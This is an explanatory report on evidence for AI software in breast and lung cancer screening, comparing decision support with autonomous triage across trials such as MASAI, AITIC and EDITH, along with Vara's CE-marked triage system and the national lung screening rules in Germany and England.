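Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, so the detection rates given earlier are modelled. This adjustment can only account for what the researchers recorded, not for a radiologist's impression that something about a scan looked odd. PRAIM's result is more believable because MASAI, a randomised trial, also found a rise in detection. PRAIM adds evidence that the gain can persist in ordinary practice, where readers use the software as they choose.

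### Before and after in Córdoba

From March 2021, all ten radiologists in Córdoba's screening programme had to read mammograms with Transpara's marks and scores on view. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* compares 11,998 women screened in the following year with 11,998 screened in the year before, matched on age, breast density and type of scan. Some women had ordinary mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays.

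| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 70 | 108 |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Recall rate | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Average size of cancers | 20.6 mm | 16.4 mm |

The programme recalled 84 more women and found 38 more cancers, so there was just over one extra false alarm for each extra cancer. Fan and colleagues estimate that European programmes with double reading accept far more, 111 false alarms for one more cancer. The rise in detection was clearer with tomosynthesis (from 5.8 to 9.6 per 1,000) than with ordinary mammograms (from 5.7 to 8.1), where it fell just short of statistical significance.

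A before-and-after comparison also captures everything else that changed between the two years. The first year began on 15 March 2020, just as Spain entered its first Covid-19 lockdown. If the pandemic delayed some women's screening, their tumours had longer to grow before the second year's scans, and detection would have risen even without AI. The study also has no data on interval cancers. The 54% rise in detection is much larger than the rise in MASAI, and may not all be due to the software.

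Transpara rated 66% of the second year's scans as low risk, and only one of the 108 cancers was in those scans. The radiologists could see the ratings, and the study counts only cancers that led to a recall, so this is weaker evidence for leaving low-risk scans unread than it appears. If both readers dismissed a cancer because its rating was low, an example of automation bias, the figures would not include it.

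Sossavi and colleagues found only one other study of AI marking that met their criteria. In that study, three American centres, where one radiologist reads each tomosynthesis scan, found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 before they introduced AI and 7.3 after. The recall rate stayed just under 12%. The two periods included only 84 cancers, so chance could explain the difference in detection.

### When AI replaces the second reader

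Marking doesn't reduce the number of readings, so programmes short of radiologists have more to gain from designs in which AI replaces a human reader. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested such a design while keeping both radiologists for every woman. The two radiologists and an AI product from Lunit independently assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. When the three did not agree, the case went to the usual consensus meeting of radiologists. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

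| Who assesses the scan | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate | Change in arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% | 21% lower |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% | 38% higher |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% | not reported |

One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, which met the study's test for noninferiority. The comparison uses the same women, so differences between groups can't explain the result, although they might in PRAIM or Córdoba. But both radiologists and the AI assessed every woman, so the study can't measure how many interval cancers would follow if a programme used only one radiologist and the AI.

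The fall in arbitration was unusual. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial readings but sent many more cases to arbitration.

| Simulation | Scans | Change in arbitration | Cancers per 1,000 with AI and one radiologist | Cancers per 1,000 with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Denmark, higher AI threshold | 257,671 | 38% higher | 5.13 | 5.74 |
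| Southern Denmark, lower AI threshold | 257,671 | 78% higher | 5.53 | 5.74 |
| United Kingdom and Hungary | 275,900 | 270% higher | 9.72 | 10.12 |
| Western Australia | 108,970 | 305% higher | 6.37 | 6.97 |

Arbitration rises because the AI and the radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. Radiologists have similar training and tend to find the same things suspicious. Software may flag a scan for a feature that a radiologist would dismiss, and another human must then settle the disagreement. Raising the threshold for flagging a scan reduces these disagreements. In Western Australia, a higher threshold cut the increase in arbitration from 305% to 113%. But it also gives the AI fewer chances to catch cancers the radiologist missed, and the Danish figures suggest that detection falls somewhat as a result. Arbitration fell in ScreenTrustCAD, possibly because its software seems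 to have raised few false alarms. On its own, the software would have recalled only about half as many women as two radiologists did.

The detection rates in these simulations are probably too low. When the AI flagged a past scan that the first radiologist had called normal, the researchers had to guess what an arbiter would have decided. They used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the second radiologist's opinion. A cancer that only the AI noticed would therefore count as missed, because the second radiologist had also called the scan normal. An arbiter who could see the AI's mark might have recalled the woman. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work by the Australian group showing that this method underestimates detections and recalls, and they call for trials with live arbitration.

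Across all 13 studies in the review, the pooled detection rate with AI was 1.01 times that of ordinary reading. This average combines very different uses of AI, and the data predate PRAIM and the final MASAI results. The review's triage category includes MASAI alongside simulations that left scans unread, so the category's 11% reduction in recalls can't be attributed to decision support. In MASAI's interim data, the recall rate was slightly higher with AI, at 2.15% compared with 2.04% without it.

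### How much time does this save?

Extra arbitration could cancel the time saved on reading, depending on how many more scans need it, how long each takes and how many radiologists are involved. In Western Australia, the lower threshold sent 15 more scans in every 100 to arbitration. In Norway, two or three radiologists discuss each disputed case, and Hovda and colleagues allow five minutes for the discussion and one minute for an ordinary reading. With the Australian increase and the Norwegian working times, a programme of 100,000 women would save about 1,670 hours of reading but add about 3,130 hours of radiologists' time in discussions. With the Danish increase of 2.2 scans per 100, it would add only about 460 hours and keep most of the saving. The extra cases would also take much less time if a single radiologist arbitrated them.

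The English study described earlier, in which human readers arbitrated real disagreements between radiologists and AI, supports the more optimistic view. The trade article *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that arbitration rose but the total screening workload still fell. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare reports that reading time fell by almost a third in one part of the wider research project.

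Even a large cut in reading time may free only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and found that radiologists there spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Reading is quick, and the same radiologists also assess recalled women and examine patients who come in with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers would halve the time spent reading, and a reduction like the 44% in MASAI would free about 4% of the radiologists' total working time.

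| Screening task in Norway, 2024 | Full-time years of radiologists' work |
|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 6.5 |
| Consensus meetings | 2.9 |
| Assessing recalled women | 6.2 |

These estimates may overstate how much work AI could save, because they allow a minute for each reading, more than double the typical time. If each reading takes 30 seconds, and radiologists work somewhat more days a year than the main estimate assumes, all the reading in Norway would take only 3.0 full-time years, and replacing half of it would save 1.5. Hovda and colleagues also note that buying the software, testing it locally and monitoring it would take money and staff time.

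A rise in recalls could cancel the reading time AI saves, because each recalled woman needs about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that an increase in Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 full-time years of assessment, more than the 3.2 years AI would save on reading. On the same assumptions, the break-even point is a recall rate of just under 5%. The small rise in MASAI's interim data would offset very little of the saving, while the rise in Córdoba would offset a good deal more. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI may be better detection, with time savings secondary.

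### EDITH, a trial of two designs at once

In November 2026 the United Kingdom began recruiting for EDITH, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes as a £10 million programme involving nearly 700,000 women over three years. Cambridge University Hospitals is the first of about 30 planned sites. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and sets out three arms:

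- In the control arm, two human experts read each mammogram without AI.
- In the first AI arm, one expert reads the mammogram and the AI then acts as the second reader, looking for cancers the expert may have missed.
- In the second AI arm, the AI goes first. One expert reads the scans it rates low and two read those it rates high, all knowing the AI's rating. Scans with very high scores always go to arbitration.

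The first AI arm resembles ScreenTrustCAD's combination of one radiologist and AI, and the second resembles MASAI. In both arms, at least one human expert reads every image and humans settle disagreements, so neither tests autonomous triage. The trial will compare each AI arm with double reading, but its registration lists no direct comparison between the two AI arms.

The researchers will randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day goes through the same process. Women take part unless they opt out. University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains that women who opt out will have two human readers and no AI. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and four companies are taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.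 MASAI tested only one product, but towards the end of this trial the researchers will run all the products on its stored mammograms to compare their accuracy across types of X-ray machine and groups of women, including by ethnicity and breast density.

EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will look for a difference of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on the difference in MASAI's interim results. Each AI arm must also be noninferior on recalls, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000 women. An arm with exactly one additional cancer detected and two additional recalls per 1,000 women would cause one additional false alarm for every additional cancer.

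EDITH's main analysis will take place before data on interval cancers are available, so its first results may show that AI finds more cancers without showing whether women are better off. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, wants to avoid unnecessary recalls and overdiagnosis, The New Statesman reports. To help detect overdiagnosis, the researchers will record the size, type and grade of each cancer, and how many cancers appear at the next screen three years later. The final analysis will add interval cancers. With about 220,000 women per arm, four times as many as in MASAI, the trial could measure a change in the interval cancer rate roughly twice as precisely, although randomising by clinic day will reduce that advantage somewhat.

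In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The Norwegian figures support that warning. According to The New Statesman, Fiona Gilbert, EDITH's other leader, told the BBC that the number of imaging examinations grows by 8% a year. If British radiologists divide their time as Norwegian ones do, a one-off saving of 4.5% would offset little more than six months of that growth.

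The College's president, Katharine Halliday, had also raised a concern about safety when the government announced the trial's funding. In *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, she said that AI "carries major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential as the health service adopts it. She also said that patients must trust AI and find it acceptable. EDITH's researchers will measure part of that by counting the women who opt out and asking some of them why.

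## What happens when low-risk mammograms are not read?

AITIC, a prospective trial in Córdoba, tested autonomous triage, which MASAI and EDITH did not. It compared autonomous triage with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. Earlier evidence came almost entirely from simulations on stored scans.

### Early simulations

In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues ran AI software on mammograms from the area served by Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Their sample included 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without, according to the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that they estimated how many cancers would have been missed if radiologists had skipped the 60%, 70% or 80% of scans with the lowest scores. They concluded that the software could clear many women by itself without missing any cancer that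 radiologists had found.

The same study also examined women with high scores whose mammograms two radiologists had called normal. A significant proportion of the cancers diagnosed later, between screens or at the next round, were in this group. Further imaging, such as an MRI scan, might have found some of them sooner. However, women with cancer made up about 7% of the sample, more than ten times their share in an ordinary screening programme, so each healthy woman had to represent about a dozen.

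A year later, José Luis Raya-Povedano and colleagues simulated autonomous triage on nearly 16,000 examinations in Córdoba, where AITIC later took place. AuntMinnie reports that the software could have spared radiologists from reading more than 70% of the examinations without reducing sensitivity, for both ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. Tomosynthesis with AI triage also did better than double reading of ordinary mammograms, which the researchers thought could help programmes adopt it.

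The German "decision referral" study by Leibig and colleagues (2022) used a much larger collection, of nearly 1.2 million images from eight screening sites. The software alone reported the 63% of examinations that were most clearly normal, and a radiologist read the rest. Ridley reports in *Radiologists and AI* that this division of work improved overall accuracy. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that now has a certificate for autonomous triage.

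Later simulations had similar results. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes*, a systematic review, found that triage and decision referral reduced reading by 40–90%, and that cancer detection was noninferior when researchers chose cautious thresholds. Several of the datasets it covered had incomplete follow-up for interval cancers.

### What stored scans cannot show

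A simulation reuses radiologists' past decisions, so it can't show whether they would read scans differently once software had removed most of the normal ones and marked suspicious areas on the rest.

It also gives an incomplete picture of which women had cancer. If the software gave a high score to a scan that both radiologists had passed, nobody tested the woman further at the time. If she had cancer, researchers learn of it only if it is diagnosed later, during the study's follow-up. The same applies to a cancer that the radiologists and the software both missed.

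Some risks arise only in live use. A new X-ray machine may shift the AI's scores, or a technician may position a breast badly and cut off part of the image. A radiologist who opens the image might notice the bad positioning and ask for a new image, but with autonomous triage no one opens the image if the AI scores it as low-risk.

### AITIC

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies in parallel to each scan from women enrolled between March 2022 and January 2024. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI system Transpara first rated the scan's risk. Low-risk scans counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

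The table combines the trial's rates with the counts in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | 15.2% higher (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 | as above |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | 14.8% higher (9.0% to 20.6%) |
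| Radiologists' reading workload | – | – | 63.6% lower |

The researchers tested whether the AI strategy was noninferior to standard reading, and it failed that test on recalls. Allegretto reports that it passed, but the paper's abstract is explicit that it did not, and even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 9% rise in recalls.

The AI strategy led to about 220 more recalls and 30 more detected cancers, or roughly six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That ratio is very good compared with the 111 that Fan and colleagues estimate for European programmes. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

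The extra recalls would offset part of the time radiologists save. Cutting the reading workload by 63.6% means about 40,000 fewer readings, which would save roughly 280 hours at 25 seconds per reading, the typical time in Norway. If each extra recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as in the Norwegian estimates, the 220 extra recalls would use up most of that saving. If each reading takes a minute, the saving is larger and the recalls would use up about a third of it. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram, so the share for Córdoba is probably nearer a third.

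The lack of arbitration in Córdoba may also have contributed to the extra recalls. A consensus meeting might have rejected some of them, and perhaps missed some of the extra cancers as a result.

### Leaving scans unread lost cancers, and AI support found more

The AI strategy found more cancers overall, but it missed some that standard reading found. According to OncoDaily, the two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with the AI strategy and 24 only with standard reading. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the software had rated low-risk, and the other 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with the AI's support and passed.

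The AI strategy therefore missed 11 cancers by leaving the low-risk scans unread. On the scans that radiologists still read, it found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found, a net gain of 41. Subtracting the 11 gives the overall gain of 30.

Any two sets of radiologists will disagree about some cancers, even without AI. But if the AI had made no difference, each set should have found about the same number of cancers that the other missed. The actual split was 54 to 13, which is far too uneven to be chance. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much came from radiologists having fewer scans to read and knowing that the software had not cleared those scans.

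An unread scan can't lead to a recall, so the rise in recalls must also have come from the scans still read. Leaving scans unread can only have reduced recalls, so AI-supported reading must have added more than the net increase of 220.

Bernstein and colleagues would call the 11 cancers net misses, since radiologists did find them. If the workload figure counts readings, about 19,900 scans went unread, which gives one net miss per 1,800 or so unread scans. The 11 were nearly 6% of the cancers that standard reading found. The framework subtracts the 41 extra cancers, which makes the balance clearly favourable.

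It is less clear whether autonomous triage was responsible for those 41. A programme could give its radiologists AI support and still have them read every scan. If they then found the 11 cancers as well, detection would be about 7.6 per 1,000, compared with 7.3 in the AI strategy and 6.3 with standard reading. Compared with that approach, triage would save time but miss some cancers.

Radiologists might not find all 11, though, if they could see the low ratings. In the earlier Córdoba study, where they could see the ratings, only one of 108 cancers was in a low-risk scan, compared with 11 of the 198 cancers found by standard reading in AITIC. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that some radiologists dismiss a cancer because the scan has a low rating.

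Reading each of the 19,900 scans twice, at 25 seconds per reading, takes about 280 hours, or 25 hours for each of those 11 cancers. Tomosynthesis would increase the time, as would any false alarms among the low-risk scans.

### Ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis

The combined results hide a large difference between the two types of scan. About 17,000 women had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and 14,000 had tomosynthesis, according to RT Medical's *AITIC Study Confirms AI Readiness for Routine Breast Screening*. These numbers make it possible to convert the trial's rates into approximate counts.

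| | Ordinary mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 17,000 | about 14,000 |
| Reduction in reading workload | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers missed because scans went unread | 2 | 9 |
| Net gain in cancers among scans still read | about 29 | about 12 |
| Overall change in cancers found | about 27 more | about 3 more |
| Change in recall rate | 1.3 percentage points higher | little change |

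With ordinary mammograms, nearly all the effect came from AI-supported reading, which found more cancers and led to more recalls. Radiologists found two cancers among the about 10,600 scans that the software cleared, or one per 5,300 scans.

With tomosynthesis, the software missed nine cancers in about 9,200 cleared scans, or one in 1,000. The eleven cancers missed across both types of scan are too few for a precise comparison, but a nine-to-two split would be unusual if the risk were the same for both. One possible explanation is that radiologists can see some cancers in the three-dimensional images which this version of the software, Transpara 1.7, did not recognise. Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for more research on AI in tomosynthesis.

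The stable detection rate for tomosynthesis in AITIC could give a misleading impression of safety. Triage missed some cancers, and the rate stayed stable only because AI-supported reading found about as many additional cancers in other women. The 2021 simulation from the same hospital had suggested that triage would not reduce sensitivity in tomosynthesis.

A more recent Norwegian simulation also found that this approach would miss few cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the study, in which Moshina and colleagues used 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the higher-scoring scans to radiologists would have reduced reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The software did no better when it could also compare a woman's scan with her earlier ones.

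### No woman depended on the AI alone

Every woman in AITIC also had standard double reading, including those whose scans the AI strategy left unread, which is how the researchers know about the 11 cancers. In a randomised trial, women whose scans were left unread would have received a normal result, and no one would have known which of them a radiologist would have recalled. A paired trial like AITIC also needs fewer women because it compares two strategies on the same scans.

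But the design can't show what happens to women whose cancers the AI strategy misses. Some of the 11 cancers might have caused symptoms within months. Others might have been found at the next screen two years later without harm from the delay, and one or two might never have caused any trouble. Standard reading brought all these women to a doctor at the time, so nobody will learn how much a delay would have harmed them. For the same reason, the trial can't measure the interval cancer rate of a programme that relies on autonomous triage.

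Follow-up could still fill part of the gap. Interval cancers among the low-risk scans would be ones that both the software and the standard readers had missed, so adding them to the 11 would give a better estimate of gross misses. The trial's published results don't include interval cancers. The last women joined in January 2024 and were due for their next screen in January 2026, only two months before the paper appeared, and counting interval cancers also takes time. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, describes the trial as ongoing.

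RT Medical, which sells imaging technology, sees AITIC and MASAI together as evidence that AI is ready for routine use. The researchers are more cautious and want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme stops reading low-risk scans, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

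### Dropping only the second reading

In a 2026 French study of a more limited change, Tourasse and colleagues asked whether software could identify mammograms that don't need a second reading. In France, a second radiologist routinely reads a mammogram only if the first has called it normal, as Santé publique France's *Evaluation of the Breast Cancer Screening Program* explains. Women with a suspicious first reading go straight to further tests.

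The study used 55,589 mammograms from 42,419 women aged 50 to 74. According to MedPath's registry entry for the study, *Evaluation of the Potential Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Solution*, the scans were from 2015 to 2019 and the first reader had called them normal or benign. The dates allowed two years of follow-up. The software, MammoScreen, scores each scan from 1 to 10. It rated 77% of the scans as low-risk.

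Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports 183 additional recalls and 12 cancers. It attributes the recalls to the AI, but the software scored these mammograms retrospectively and could not have recalled anyone. The recalls almost certainly came from the original second readers. The interval cancer rates in the table come from RT Medical, and the interval cancer counts were calculated from those rates.

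| | Rated low-risk | Not rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | about 42,600 | about 13,000 |
| Cancers found by the second reading | 1 | 11 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.47 | 2.16 |
| Interval cancers | about 20 | about 28 |

Skipping the second reading of the low-risk scans would have meant missing one cancer. The second readers spent about 300 hours on those scans, at 25 seconds each.

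The low-risk group contained about 21 known cancers. Two radiologists had already missed 20 of them, so leaving these scans unread would have added only one missed cancer. The second reading was therefore of little help to the women the software rated as low-risk. More than half of the interval cancers were in the 23% of scans that the software did not rate as low-risk, so a closer look at those scans might have led to some earlier diagnoses.

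A radiologist had already read every scan in the study, which excluded any cancer that this first reader caught. The software might have rated some of those cancers as low-risk, as Transpara did with 11 cancers in AITIC, so these results do not show that 77% of mammograms could go entirely unread. Of the five jobs described earlier, the French design uses AI for deciding whether a scan gets one reader or two.

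A prospective French trial of the same idea was recruiting in 2025, with a target of 5,000 women whose first reading was normal. In one arm, scans that the AI clears skip the second reading. According to MedPath, however, each woman's result comes from both arms, and she is recalled if either is positive. As in AITIC, no woman's result depends on the AI's clearance alone. At the rate in the earlier study, second readers would find only about one cancer among 5,000 women, so the trial can measure costs and workload but will provide little evidence about missed cancers.

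### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that its software had received a CE mark for autonomous triage. A CE mark allows a company to sell a device in the European Union. Vara says the product is the first in the world certified to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Under the EU's medical device rules, it is a class IIb device, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

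According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised screening examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal. It excludes women with symptoms and diagnostic work. At least one radiologist must read each remaining examination, whereas in AITIC two radiologists with AI support read all the remaining scans, and the extra cancers they found outnumbered those missed in the unread scans. AITIC does not show whether one radiologist would do as well.

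Vara cites PRAIM as "an important evidence base" in its press release, which VI Partners, one of its investors, republished as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). Constantin objects that PRAIM, which Vara funded, tested a different use of the software. The objection is sound, because the radiologists in PRAIM still read every scan tagged as normal (Eisemann et al.).

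PRAIM offers indirect evidence. Its radiologists found about one cancer in every 7,700 tagged examinations, compared with one in 5,300 for ordinary mammograms in AITIC. But they could see the tags, which may have led them to dismiss some cancers and made the software look safer than it was. AITIC's comparison came from standard reading, so it is a better test of what the software misses.

Vara's announcement does not give the share of scans the certified system would clear, or the number of cancers expected among them. Constantin also notes that the company has not named the notified body, the organisation that assesses a device before it receives the CE mark. Vara puts its share of the German screening programme at more than 50% in the press release and more than 60% in its own post on the same day.

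### How ATMON works

Vara attributes the certification mainly to Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON), a system that supervises the AI while it is in use. The company says ATMON first sets an operating point for each screening site, which determines the scans the software may clear there. It then tracks changes in the site's X-ray equipment, the software's condition, daily signs of its performance, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

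Vara compares this to an aircraft's autopilot, which hands control back to the pilots in difficult conditions. The company says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019 and based ATMON on that experience. It also says ATMON provides the continuous human oversight the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

Some changes that can make a fixed threshold unsafe, such as a new X-ray machine or a sudden jump in the share of scans cleared, would be visible within days. A modest rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year finds about ten cancers a month. If the software began to miss one cancer in 20, the site would find one fewer every two months, which is well within chance variation. Vara has not said how ATMON would distinguish such a drop from chance.

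Autonomous triage is available to screening programmes across Europe, according to the press release, but its use depends on national guidelines and each country's readiness. Vara writes that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow" and expects the certificate to lead to more prospective research first. The company has not named any programme that uses it.

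## What has lung cancer screening shown about both uses?

Germany and England require nodule-detection software in their lung screening programmes, though neither requires AI for mammograms. Both countries use the software only for decision support. Most research on autonomous triage in lung screening uses stored scans.

### Germany reads first without the software

Germany prohibited lung screening for people without symptoms until July 2024. BMUV's *Ordinance on the Permissibility of Using Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2024), issued by the federal environment ministry, then allowed it for heavy smokers aged 50 to 75, including some who have quit. Statutory health insurance has covered it since 1 April 2026. The ordinance fixes the order of reading:

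1. A radiologist reads the scan without software.
2. The same radiologist reads it again with software that detects nodules, measures their volume and calculates how fast they are growing.
3. If she finds nothing that needs follow-up, the result is normal and nobody else reads the scan.
4. If she thinks the person needs another scan within 12 months, or prompt tests for cancer, a second radiologist at a specialist lung cancer institution reads the scan independently, in the same two steps.
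5. The two radiologists then agree on a result.

BMUV's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Lung Cancer Screening Ordinance* (2024) explains that radiologists first read the scan without the software so that it doesn't influence them, then read it again with the software to catch what they overlooked. This order leaves little room to save time, because radiologists have already read the whole scan before the software helps.

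The ministry expects about 30% of scans to need a second radiologist. It cites the German mammography programme as evidence that second readings work. In that programme, however, both radiologists read every mammogram, so the second can find a cancer that the first missed. In lung screening, the second radiologist never sees a scan that the first called normal. She can stop a false alarm or bring a follow-up forward, but only the software can draw attention to a nodule on a scan that the first radiologist would otherwise call normal.

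That makes the quality of the software important, and German radiologists have complained that nobody guarantees it. *Germany's lung cancer screening is here, now the hard work starts* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) covers a congress in Leipzig six weeks after the launch, where Jörg Barkhausen, of the university hospital in Lübeck, pointed out that a CE mark does not guarantee a product's performance. Certified products can differ in what they detect, and no standard performance criteria exist for screening software. The ordinance lists the functions the software must have, such as measuring volume, but sets no minimum accuracy.

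The two readers may also use products from different companies, and some products may not process earlier scans taken under another protocol. That could complicate follow-up, since a stable nodule could appear to grow if two products trace its edge differently.

### England pairs one radiologist with the software

In England's lung screening programme, one radiologist normally reads each scan. NHS England's *Quality assurance standards prepared for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme* (2025) make detection software a minimum requirement and call for double reading of only the first 25 scans that each radiologist reports. Radiologists whose results later stand out from their colleagues' may return to double reading temporarily.

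NHS England requires the software to average fewer than two false positives per scan, and tells radiologists to dismiss plainly inflammatory nodules even if the software has flagged them. The false-positive limit goes beyond Germany's requirements, but the English software standards set no minimum share of nodules that the software must find, so a product could meet the limit by marking very little.

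The English report form records whether the software was available and includes an option for when it failed to process the scan. Under decision support, the radiologist can still read the scan without the software. Autonomous triage would need a rule that sends a human every scan the software fails to process.

England's requirement goes further than the advice of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses technologies for the health service. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software* (2023), NICE found too little evidence to recommend any product for lung screening, but it allows screening centres to use the software alongside a clinician if they collect evidence on how well it works. For people who have a chest CT for other reasons, NICE restricts the software to research.

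NICE's committee considered 13 products and found no relevant published evidence for five of them. Five studies, covering four products, compared reading with and without software in people attending screening. In nearly all of these studies, readers using the software detected more of the people who had nodules but also flagged more people who did not. No study compared two products directly, so the committee could not say which was best, essentially the same problem that Barkhausen raises.

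In the committee's economic model, which assumed a price of £2 per scan, reading with software was slightly cheaper and more effective than reading without it. However, the model was of a hypothetical product assembled from several sources of data, and the committee treated the results as indicative only.

### More nodules, but how many more cancers?

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a 2024 systematic review in *Thorax*, covered this evidence up to March 2023. Its 11 studies tested six products on 19,770 people, and the reviewers judged all 11 to be at high risk of bias. With AI, readers were faster and their sensitivity for malignant nodules rose by 3 to 15 percentage points, but their specificity fell by 6 to 8 points.

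The reviewers applied these figures to a million people screened, assuming that 0.5% had cancer. AI would find 150 to 750 more cancers and send 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer for follow-up scans, or about 80 to 530 people for each extra cancer found.

The balance improves when cancer is more common. AuntMinnieEurope reports that doctors in HANSE, a German screening study, found 111 cancers in roughly 10,000 examinations, or 1.1%. At that rate, with the same changes in accuracy, between about 36 and 240 people would have unnecessary follow-up for each extra cancer found. That range is still too wide to show whether the software is worth using.

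A trial has since tested the software in ordinary practice. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to have their scans read with or without AI. Ten chest radiologists shared the reading and graded nodules with Lung-RADS, an American scale on which categories 1 and 2 are negative and 3 and 4 are positive.

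| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 447 | 464 |
| Average reading time | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Radiologist reported any nodule of 4 mm or more | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Positive result (Lung-RADS 3 or 4) | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Radiologist advised a follow-up scan | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 |

Positive results rose by nearly two-thirds, and the number of people advised to have another scan doubled, from about 34 to 68. No participant received a lung cancer diagnosis during about seven months of follow-up. Some of the extra nodules could still prove to be slow-growing cancers, but so far the trial has shown no benefit from finding them.

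The participants had booked general health check-ups at a hospital in Seoul, and the researchers did not select them for heavy smoking. Cancer is probably rarer among them than among people in the English or German programmes, so the trial may understate how useful the software would be in those programmes.

The difference in reading time could easily be due to chance, but the trial did not show the time savings seen in earlier studies. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* reports two explanations from the researchers. The software did not fit smoothly into the hospital's image system, and radiologists may examine a scan more carefully when the AI's output will affect a real patient. NICE's committee had anticipated this. All nine reading-time studies it considered favoured the software, but they took place at least partly in laboratory-like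 conditions.

In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers with no loss of specificity. One likely reason for the difference is that mammography software scores the likelihood of cancer, while much lung software detects nodules, which are common and usually harmless. Most of the extra nodules that lung software helps radiologists notice will therefore be harmless.

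Software that judges whether a nodule is malignant might avoid this. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a 2026 study, led by Jamie Schroeder of Georgetown University, in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for early lung cancer from 59% to 73% with almost no change in specificity. However, radiologists in a reader study like this know their answers will not affect anyone's care.

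*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also found that radiologists had higher sensitivity for nodules when they used AI. False positives per scan rose in four of the five studies that counted them, but the data were too patchy to estimate the increase. Radiologists took somewhat longer when they read scans unaided before consulting the software, as Germany requires, although that difference could be due to chance.

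### Support and triage on the same scans

One small study, described by Hall (2025), compared the two uses directly by simulating several ways of using one AI product on scans of 366 people from an earlier screening trial. In one, the AI was an assistant that supported the radiologist on every scan. In another, it was a pre-screener that decided which scans the radiologist would read, which is autonomous triage. In a third, the radiologist would look again if the AI found something she had missed.

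Only pre-screening improved on unaided reading in all three measures listed in the review *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*. It lowered the recall rate from 22.1% to 20.8%, raised specificity from 88.8% to 90.3% and cut average reading time from 164 to 143 seconds.

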